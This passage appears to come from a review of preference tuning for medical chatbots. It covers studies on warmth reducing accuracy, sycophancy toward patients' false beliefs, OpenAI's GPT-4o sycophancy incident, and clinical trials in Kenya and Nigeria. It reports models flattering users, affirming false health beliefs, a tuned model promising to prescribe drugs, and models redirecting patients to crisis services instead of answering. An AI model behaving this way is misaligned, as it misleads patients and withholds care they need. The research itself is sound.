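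A very small Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, was tuned on the rewritten consultations in three ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitated the soothing replies. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learned to prefer the soothing reply to the doctor's original. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from answers individually labeled good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs.

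Every DPO pair therefore labeled a doctor's own answer as the worse one. If GPT-4o mini copied the facts faithfully, both answers contained the same medicine and the model learned mostly about tone. Tsai and Chen don't report any check by clinicians, either of the rewrites or of the finished models. They relied on automatic scores:

| | Emotional support | Word overlap with the doctor's reply |
|---|---|---|
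| Untuned model | 0.54 | 12.8 |
| Untuned model, prompted to be supportive | 0.64 | 12.3 |
| SFT | 0.64 | 27.3 |
| DPO | 0.67 | 23.8 |
| KTO | 0.63 | 27.5 |

DPO produced the most supportive answers, but asking the untuned model to be supportive gave most of that gain. The second column is the paper's evidence that the models kept their medical knowledge, but it is weak because an answer can share many words with a doctor's reply and still give the opposite advice.

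The sample answers show that these scores can miss serious errors. One patient had tested negative for HIV several times over the past three months but still feared having caught it when a condom broke. The DPO model offered a lot of comfort and then promised to prescribe antiretroviral drugs to reduce the risk. Preventive treatment has to start within about three days of exposure, so it would have been far too late, and a chatbot can't prescribe drugs. The SFT model made the nonsensical claim to the same patient that "not everyone with HIV will develop HIV".

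Another patient described burning and pins and needles in both feet. The SFT model suggested a possible nerve problem and a visit to a neurologist, while the DPO model offered sympathy and an appointment but named no possible cause. Tsai and Chen acknowledge that DPO's emphasis on comfort can reduce the information it gives. A model this small would make medical mistakes even without tuning, so these examples don't prove that the tuning caused the mistakes.

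In *Empathy by Design*, Umucu, Solis and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train models for people who care for someone with dementia. They had an AI model write two answers to each of 1,000 questions. For the chosen answer, they instructed it to use simple words and a friendly tone, avoid prescribing, and write about 100 tokens. For the rejected answer, they instructed it to use complex terminology and a rude, cold tone, recommend medication or supplements, and write about 200 tokens.

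The two answers differ in at least four ways, so the label doesn't show which difference mattered. The instructions asked for accurate terminology in both, so accuracy wasn't meant to differ. The contrast is also an easy one, and much of the training discouraged rudeness to caregivers, which is rare in chatbots anyway.

Umucu and colleagues tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and an AI judge scored all three higher for both correctness and empathy. But the judge may be unreliable. The DeepSeek model's scores for correctness and empathy both rose from 0.522 to 0.720, and the Mistral model's two sets of scores differ by only 0.001. Either someone copied figures into the wrong table or the judge barely distinguished correctness from empathy. The paper also reports the Llama model's gain in empathy as 0.03 in a table and 0.12 in the text.

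Two other automatic measures of factual consistency also improved, but the paper reports no check by clinicians. It doesn't measure whether the tuned models recommended medication less often, although that was the clearest safety rule in the training data.

### Changing only the tone

A much more careful experiment tried to change only the tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 ordinary conversations between people and ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 answers to be warmer, told it to preserve their exact meaning and factual accuracy, and checked a random sample of 50. They then used SFT to train five models on the warm versions: GPT-4o, Mistral Small, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

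The experiment tests whether warmth makes models less accurate even when nobody has rewarded a false answer. It used no raters or preference labels, so it doesn't test whether raters' preference for warmth has that effect.

The models' error rates rose on all four tests: by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA (medical licensing questions), 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. After accounting for differences between models and tests, the average increase was 7.4 points. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions.

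Real patients often say how they feel. Adding a sentence expressing sadness to each question widened the gap between the warm and original models to 11.9 points, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026), which has the same title, gives an example about the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call it a hoax, but a warm model called coughing "an interesting response" to a heart attack.

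Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations for the extra errors:

- **General damage from training.** The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smaller Llama model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge.
- **Shorter answers.** The warm models' answers averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the originals. Adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.
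- **Any change of style.** The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models ranged from 3 points more errors than the originals to 13 points fewer.

They also prompted three of the original models to be warm. Accuracy again tended to fall, but the drops were smaller and less consistent.

The cold training is the best of these controls because it used the same conversations and the same method. But cold answers are also more concise, and learning to be concise might help a model on factual tests, which would exaggerate the difference between warm and cold training.

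### Warmth or the training data?

In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues argued in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the experiment needed a neutral control. They gathered 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three 8-billion-parameter models on ChatGPT's original answers, on warm rewrites, or on rewrites whose tone depended on the topic. The table shows the percentage of MedQA questions that each model got right.

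| | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59% | 66% | 68% |
| Original answers | 57% | 63% | 58% |
| Warm rewrites | 56% | 62% | 59% |
| Tone varied by topic | 61% | 61% | 58% |

Training on warm answers made the models worse at medicine by almost exactly as much as training on the original answers did. A separate test of medical reasoning gave a similar result, with the warm models scoring within two points of the neutral ones. Each MedQA score comes from 500 questions, so an effect of two or three points could have gone unnoticed, but an effect of 8.6 points in all three models would have been hard to miss.

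Shi and colleagues conclude that the root cause of the damage was the mismatch between the training conversations and the tests, not warmth. Their conclusion is convincing for their own models, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result. They trained on nearly ten times as many conversations as the earlier study, which gives a model more opportunity to lose what it had learned. Their models were also all small, whereas the earlier cold control used only larger models, which didn't get worse overall. Both results could be right if heavy training on old chatbot conversations harms small models whatever the tone, while light training harms larger models only when the tone is warm.

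The tests also differed. Shi and colleagues scored MedQA as a multiple-choice exam, and Ibrahim and colleagues had found that warm models mostly kept their scores on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. The neutral control didn't cover sad patients with false beliefs about their health, for whom Ibrahim and colleagues found some of their largest effects.

Some of the best evidence that warmth can cause errors comes from the reply by Shi and colleagues, which also tested prompts. Prompting involves no training, so training data can't explain a resulting drop in accuracy. Llama's accuracy on the medical reasoning test was 43% with a plain prompt, 44% with a slightly friendly one, 40% with a warm one and 34% with an extremely warm one. With the warmth instructions from the earlier study, it was 22%. GPT-4o mini scored between 61% and 64% with the same five prompts and showed no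 downward trend.

Warmth can make a model less accurate, but the size of the loss, if any, depends heavily on the model. A developer can't assume that a result from one model will hold for another.

Warm wording also isn't quite the same as empathy. Ibrahim and colleagues measured warmth with an automatic score based on wording, and had people confirm that the tuned models' answers seemed warmer. Shi and colleagues had people rate individual answers for empathy. When two of these answers to the same question were compared, the same automatic score matched people's ratings of which was more empathetic only 31% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-4o acting as a judge. A model could perhaps learn to understand a patient's worry without learning to write in a warm, familiar way.

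### Going along with a patient's false belief

Patients' questions often contain mistakes, which makes sycophancy a medical risk. Ibrahim and colleagues added a wrong answer to each test question, presented as the user's own opinion. This increased errors in the original models too, but the error rate of the models trained to be warm was 11 percentage points higher than that of the originals. The warm models were also about 40% more likely to affirm the false belief.

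Research outside medicine has found a similar pattern. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) had 13 fairly small models play characters who varied in agreeableness. In nine of the models, the more agreeable characters were significantly more sycophantic. One of the other four, GPT-OSS 20B, showed a moderate trend in the opposite direction.

A model's resistance to pressure from a patient also depends on the situation. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) describes a test of ten models in which users pushed back harder and harder in medical conversations. The models' resistance varied with the clinical task, and they ranked differently in an earlier sycophancy test, so a single sycophancy score is a poor guide to how a model will respond to patients.

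These tests state the false belief openly, but real patients usually only imply it in their questions. Sambara and colleagues point out that earlier work on whether models correct patients, such as *Wait, but Tylenol Is Acetaminophen* (2024), relied on invented questions. Their own dataset, MedRedFlag, consists of the real r/AskDocs questions where they found a physician correcting a false assumption.

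Five models answered 100 of these questions. GPT-5 judged whether each answer corrected at least one false assumption and whether it went along with the question anyway. Physicians wrote a specific condition for each question that defined going along. For example, a woman with diabetes who has a red, injured toe and asks how to take out a splinter needs to be seen urgently, so any answer that explains how to remove the splinter counts as going along. GPT-5 agreed with physicians on 93% of a sample for each measure.

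| | Corrected a false assumption | Went along with the question | Went along after being told the false assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% | 33% |
| Qwen3 32B | 72% | 80% | 49% |
| MedGemma 27B | 71% | 74% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 74% | 39% |

The models usually pointed out the problem and then answered the question anyway. Out of 100 cases, GPT-5 corrected an assumption in 88 and went along with one in 73, so it did both in at least 61. In the splinter case, the woman's toe was red, and GPT-5 warned her not to remove the splinter herself if it was, but then explained how to remove it. Physicians examined ten answers in which GPT-5 had corrected an assumption, and in three of them the correction took up 5% of the text or less.

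The last column suggests that missing knowledge is only part of the problem. The researchers gave each model a list of the false assumptions, taken from the physician's reply, and GPT-5 still went along with them 60% of the time. Letting the models look up medical texts made them less likely to go along with false assumptions, but also less likely to correct the patient. MedGemma's correction rate fell from 71% to 36%.

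Like Shapira and colleagues, Sambara and colleagues suspect that part of the problem comes from letting people judge the answers to their own questions, but neither group has tested this.

The results don't show that the models were worse than physicians in general. The researchers chose the questions because one physician had corrected the patient, and nobody asked other physicians the same questions. Some might also have explained how to remove the splinter while urging the woman to see a doctor. The models are about a year old, so newer ones may do better.

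### Harmful answers and needless refusals

A health assistant can fail by helping with something dangerous or by withholding help that a patient needs. A test that counts only one of these failures is easy to pass. A model that refused every request would never give a harmful answer, and a model that challenged every question would get a perfect score on MedRedFlag. Sambara and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often models correct patients who are right.

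False alarms matter because most patients don't need correcting. GPT-5 flagged only about 3% of the r/AskDocs exchanges, and a physician who checked 60 unflagged ones found one it had missed, so the true share may be about 5%. At that rate, a model that corrects the patient in 90% of the cases where it should and 10% of the cases where it shouldn't would make 45 useful corrections and 95 needless ones per 1,000 questions. Preference pairs that teach a model to challenge patients should therefore come with many more pairs in which the chosen answer simply helps.

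Common safety tests don't cover this kind of problem. Sambara and colleagues note that tests of medical misuse contain requests such as "How can I trick my doctor?", which few well-meaning patients would send. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the models they had trained to be warm refused harmful requests about as often as the original models did, so a developer who checked only refusals would have concluded that warmth training was safe.

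Emotional language in a question can also cause a model to withhold help. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences before or after 1,664 test questions. Llama's accuracy on the medical reasoning test fell from 43% to 29%. Sometimes Llama referred the person to a crisis service instead of answering the medical question. Desperate sentences lowered accuracy the most.

Further training reduced the problem. After SFT on 4,803 examples closer to the test tasks, emotional wording lowered Llama's medical accuracy by only about four points. The effect on safety varied by model. When the examples used a professional tone for medical and safety questions, the share of Llama's answers that an AI judge considered safe rose from 81% to 89%, but Qwen's fell from 93% to 85% and DeepSeek's from 90% to 87%. Developers therefore need to retest both medical accuracy under emotional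 wording and the safety of answers after every round of tuning.

### Keeping tone and facts apart

Scoring each quality separately is one way to avoid trading accuracy for warmth. Li and colleagues did this for the questions a model asks patients, and the version with six separate attributes did slightly better than the one with a single label. But developers usually add the scores together before training, so a high score for warmth can still offset a low score for accuracy.

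In the leftover antibiotics example, the short answer, A, might score 1.0 for accuracy and 0.2 for warmth, while the sympathetic answer with the false claim, B, scores 0.6 and 0.9. With equal weights, B wins by 0.75 to 0.60. If accuracy counts for 70% of the total, A wins by 0.76 to 0.69. Even a warmer answer with the same false claim could score at most 0.72, so the higher weight is enough in this case. It might not be enough if the error were less serious.

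Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together but didn't test this. Shi and colleagues ran a small reinforcement learning experiment whose reward combined empathy with terms for length and general quality. Empathy rose, but factual recall and honesty fell. They trained one model once, so the result only suggests that a general quality score may not keep a model's answers accurate.

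A stricter approach treats safety as a constraint. The developer sets a limit on harmful errors, such as 1% of answers, and trains the model to be as helpful and warm as possible within it. In practice, the quantity to maximize becomes

average warmth − λ · (error rate − limit)

The training program raises λ, the weight on errors, when the error rate is above the limit and lowers it, to no less than zero, when the rate is below. The developer chooses how many errors to tolerate instead of deciding in advance how much warmth one error is worth. An overall limit could still allow frequent errors on urgent questions. On the Polish digestive forum, harmful replies were rare overall but common in threads about alarm symptoms. A health assistant would therefore need a separate limit for urgent questions, as well as a reliable way to detect errors. None of the experiments on warmth tested such a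 constraint, so the case for it is theoretical.

Better preference pairs are a simpler option. In the two attempts to train supportive models, the chosen answer was always the kinder one, so kindness alone predicted the label. A developer could add pairs in which both answers are equally warm but only one is correct. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist might offer.

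Shi and colleagues tried to teach models when to be warm. Their 4,803 training examples used a direct tone for mathematics, a firm one for correcting users, a professional one for medicine and a warm one for emotional support. They compared training on these examples with training on warm answers to all the same questions.

| Score after training | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
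| Medical exam questions: always warm | 59% | 68% | 66% |
| Medical exam questions: tone varied | 55% | 64% | 64% |
| Honesty under pressure: always warm | 27% | 22% | 55% |
| Honesty under pressure: tone varied | 42% | 51% | 62% |

Varying the tone made all three models more honest when a prompt pressed them to say something false, but slightly worse on medical exam questions. It also reduced sycophancy on questions of opinion, though even the best model sided with the user more than 90% of the time. A prompt asking for warmth only on emotional topics worked better for medicine, raising Llama's MedQA score from 55% to 62% and leaving GPT-4o mini's almost unchanged.

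The last option is to settle the facts first and edit the tone afterwards. A model trained on warm rewrites has to produce new facts and a new tone together, whereas an editing model starts from an answer that a physician has already written. Editing also helps with models that often refuse to give medical advice. *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* evaluated Gemini 2.5 Pro only as an editor because it refused so many questions.

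That study had five models rewrite expert answers to be clearer and more supportive. Patients' average ratings for trust rose from 2.5 out of 5 for the original answers to between 4.5 and 4.7 for the rewrites, and their ratings for emotional tone rose from 2.3 to between 4.2 and 4.9. Experts gave the originals 5.0 for accuracy but gave four of the five models' rewrites between 4.0 and 4.5, even though the models had instructions to preserve the medical content. Mixtral's rewrites kept a score of 5.0.

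The expert ratings are weak evidence. Their spread matches what two ratings, such as a 3 and a 5, would produce, so a single strict expert could account for every drop. The rewrites scored as very similar in meaning to the originals on the study's automatic measure, but the researchers acknowledge that this measure can miss a wrong dose or an omission.

If the experts were right, patients' preference labels would have favored rewrites that had lost some accuracy. But an editor, unlike a model trained to be warm, leaves an original answer to check against. A physician can compare the two versions line by line and remove any reassurance or advice the editor added.

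## Evidence from deployed systems and their users

Physicians can't check every answer from a public chatbot, so developers also learn from users' reactions. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that showed how this can go wrong.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

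OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users who click these buttons rate a single answer without comparing it to another. They are also the people who asked the question, which Shapira and colleagues suspect makes sycophancy worse. OpenAI considers the clicks useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but acknowledges that user feedback can favor agreeable answers.

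The thumbs signal may not have caused the sycophancy alone. The update also included changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Suppose the primary signal scored an honest correction 0.3 above a flattering answer, and two changes each raised the flattering answer's score by 0.2. The correction would still lead by 0.1 with either change alone, but would trail by 0.1 with both. OpenAI's account includes no comparison of the model with and without the thumbs signal, so readers can't tell how much of the sycophancy that signal caused.

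In its first post on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight. This change might discourage flattery that people tire of, but a patient can stay satisfied for years with false reassurance about a symptom.

The checks before release missed the problem. Offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. Its user trials rely partly on the same kind of clicks as the new training signal, so this trial probably shared the signal's bias. OpenAI did test the safety of health answers, but its safety tests focused mostly on malicious users.

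*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an outside account of the incident, reports that users complained the model had become obsequious. OpenAI lists mental health and emotional over-reliance among its concerns. The experiments on warm models make a loss of accuracy plausible, but OpenAI gives no example of a changed medical answer and no measure of medical accuracy before and after the update.

OpenAI's account doesn't mention physicians' labels or give the weight of any signal, so readers also can't tell how much such labels would have counted against users' clicks. Even a very large set of careful labels could have little effect if a conflicting signal from users had more weight.

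### People using chatbots in medical scenarios

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomized study with 1,298 participants in the UK to test whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right action for each, from staying home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

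The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. They collected 600 responses from each group, and also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
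| Model names one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

People using the models did much worse than the models alone. With each model, they named a relevant condition in less than 35% of their final answers and chose the right action in less than 45%. The control group chose the right action about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

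Some of the loss came from people telling the models too little. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out important information, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The rest came from how people used the replies. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were correct, so people were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

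A preference label on a single answer captures neither problem. The rater judges the answer against the question as written, so they can't account for a crucial symptom the person left out. The rater also doesn't see what the person does next. An answer that lists five possible conditions may look more complete than one that names the most urgent and says where to go, even if more people would act correctly after reading the shorter one.

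Developers could instead label whole conversations by asking people afterwards what they plan to do and comparing that with physicians' advice. This would come closer to measuring the benefit to patients, but it would give only one label for many messages. If someone with a dangerous headache decided to stay home, the label wouldn't show whether the model had failed to ask a question or the person had ignored a good warning.

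Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients, though cheaper, were a poor substitute for real people. When other language models played the patients, they named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time, both well above the human results. Their scores were also poor predictors of which scenarios people would find difficult. Li and colleagues used a simulated patient to test models that ask follow-up questions, so the gains they found may be smaller with real people.

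Participants in the study acted out a scenario, without the fear or pain of a real illness, and the models date from 2024. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but the three tested already had enough to name a relevant condition over 90% of the time. The study doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because no group used the same model without that tuning.

### Tests of triage

Chatbots can also give the wrong advice about urgency when the user has done nothing to cause the error. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) describes a test in which chatbots treated 52% of emergency cases as less serious than they were. Cornelisse and colleagues cite an independent evaluation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's product for health questions, that found substantial limitations and a lack of clarity about the product's purpose. Researchers led by Penn State reported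 in 2026 that chatbots were nearly 76% accurate on everyday health questions.

These tests score finished products, so a triage score can't show why a chatbot understated an emergency. Raters may have preferred reassuring answers, the chatbot may have lacked the medical knowledge, or its developer's instructions may have caused the error.

### A safety net for clinicians in Kenya

A tool for clinicians avoids some of these problems because a trained person collects the symptoms and decides what to do with the advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied one such tool, AI Consult, at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. AI Consult uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit. It shows green for no concerns, yellow for advice, and red for a safety warning that interrupts the clinician.

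Penda randomly gave about half of its clinicians access to AI Consult. The study covered 39,849 visits, and 108 physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented one treatment error in about every 14 visits, which implies that the share of visits with such an error fell from about 57% to 49%.

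The physicians rated only the written notes, and AI Consult made the notes longer. By the end of the study, the median length was 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from better record-keeping. Agreement between raters was also low, with a kappa of 0.22 on whether a visit contained a treatment error.

Treatment errors fell by 21.5% when GPT-4.1 rated the notes and by 12.7% when physicians did. Korom and colleagues suggest the difference may arise because AI Consult had already used a language model to assess the notes, so clinicians had in effect been writing for a similar model.

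How Penda introduced the tool also mattered. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which wasn't statistically significant. Managers then coached clinicians and showed them how often they left red warnings unresolved, and the larger reduction came in the following weeks.

Patients reported no clear benefit. Only about 39% answered a follow-up call about a week after their visit. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

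Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested a nearly identical version at Penda in a randomized trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. Among 9,347 patients, this occurred in 2.2% of those whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the margin of error included no effect.

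Reviewers again preferred the AI group's notes, with about 1.7 times the odds of rating the treatment plan appropriate. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's true effect lies between 13 fewer treatment failures and one more per 1,000 patients, so a modest benefit is still possible. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of 1,000 cases with red warnings, even though experts considered the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92%. Michigan Public (2026) reports that one Penda clinician credits AI Consult with catching a child's condition that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, a kind of benefit that can be real but too rare to change an average.

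AI Consult runs on a general model with instructions and examples in its prompt, and Penda didn't fine-tune the model. Both studies compare clinicians with and without the tool, so they can't show what preference tuning contributed.

### Raters who had met the patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether notes are a good basis for judging care. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, health workers examined patients, drafted care plans and revised them after feedback from a language model. A physician independently examined and treated each patient, then rated both versions of the health worker's plan without knowing which was which.

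The feedback changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients. But among the 450 patients in the main comparison, physicians found errors in about 64% of the original plans, and the error rate for the revised plans was only 0.9 percentage points lower, a difference well within the margin of error.

Academic physicians also reviewed the records of 59 of the patients. The table shows by how many percentage points the revisions changed each group's ratings of the same plans.

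| | Academic physicians, from records | Physicians who had examined the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Plan contains an error | −15.8 | −3.6 |
| Plan risks short-term harm | −12.5 | −5.0 |
| Plan risks long-term harm | −8.4 | −6.5 |
| Plan is less harmful than the other version | +25.4 | −7.1 |

All the academic physicians' differences were statistically significant, and none of the treating physicians' were. The last row is in effect a preference label, and the two groups leaned in opposite directions on it. Training on the academic physicians' choices would have rewarded the model's advice, while the treating physicians' choices gave no clear reason to reward it.

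Either group of physicians may have been right. The academic physicians had more training, and Abaluck and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, whose long-term risks the academics may have judged better. But the treating physicians may have known that a patient was unlikely to keep up a more aggressive treatment. The researchers had picked these 59 cases because the treating physicians had rated the original plan as very harmful or had seen a large change between versions.

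Laboratory tests gave a less subjective check. The model's advice led health workers to order fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for urinary infections and anemia, and it didn't help them find more people with any of these conditions.

The health workers said the model helped them provide better care in 95% of visits and reported an error in only 0.5%. But when they finished their part in the study, 56% agreed that its advice had contained errors. Reporting an error during a visit meant writing an explanation, which probably discouraged them. At Penda, clinicians rated only 12.5% of AI Consult's responses, and 94.5% of those ratings were a thumbs-up. A developer who used such feedback as labels would learn very little about the errors that users didn't notice or didn't report.

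Patients' behavior can also be a misleading measure of care. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of Penda's patients who received an inappropriate medicine sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. They suggest that patients were more content when given the medicine they thought they needed. If a developer treated seeking care elsewhere as a sign of bad care, the model could learn to recommend unnecessary drugs.

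### Trials from autumn 2026

*Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs* (Hwang, November 2026) reported a small trial with dialysis patients in South Korea. Fifteen clinical experts first rated four models' answers to patients' questions, and GPT-4o scored highest for accuracy and safety. Hwang then tested two chatbots built on GPT-4o, one of which used the patient's clinical details.

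In one trial, patients with a personalized chatbot reported less need for information about medicines and diet after four weeks than those with a general one, averaging 2.93 on a five-point scale compared with 3.86. But the personalized chatbot wasn't significantly better than standard care, and only 14 patients in each group completed the trial. Because both chatbots used the same model, the trial tests personalization rather than preference tuning.

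Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) covers a single-hospital study funded by Google's parent company. Physicians watched every chat and never had to stop one on preset safety grounds, although they corrected or added to as many as six. With no stops in 98 chats, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the chatbot improved care or whether preference tuning helped.

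Researchers could use Bean and colleagues' method to isolate the effect of preference tuning fairly cheaply. They could prepare three versions of one model, the first with only supervised fine-tuning, the second further tuned on users' labels and the third further tuned on physicians' labels for the same questions. They would randomly assign people to a version and record which action each person chose. With 600 responses per version, they would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about eight percentage points between any two. Participant fees would total about £2,000 if 900 people each completed two scenarios for £2.25, the amount Bean and colleagues paid.
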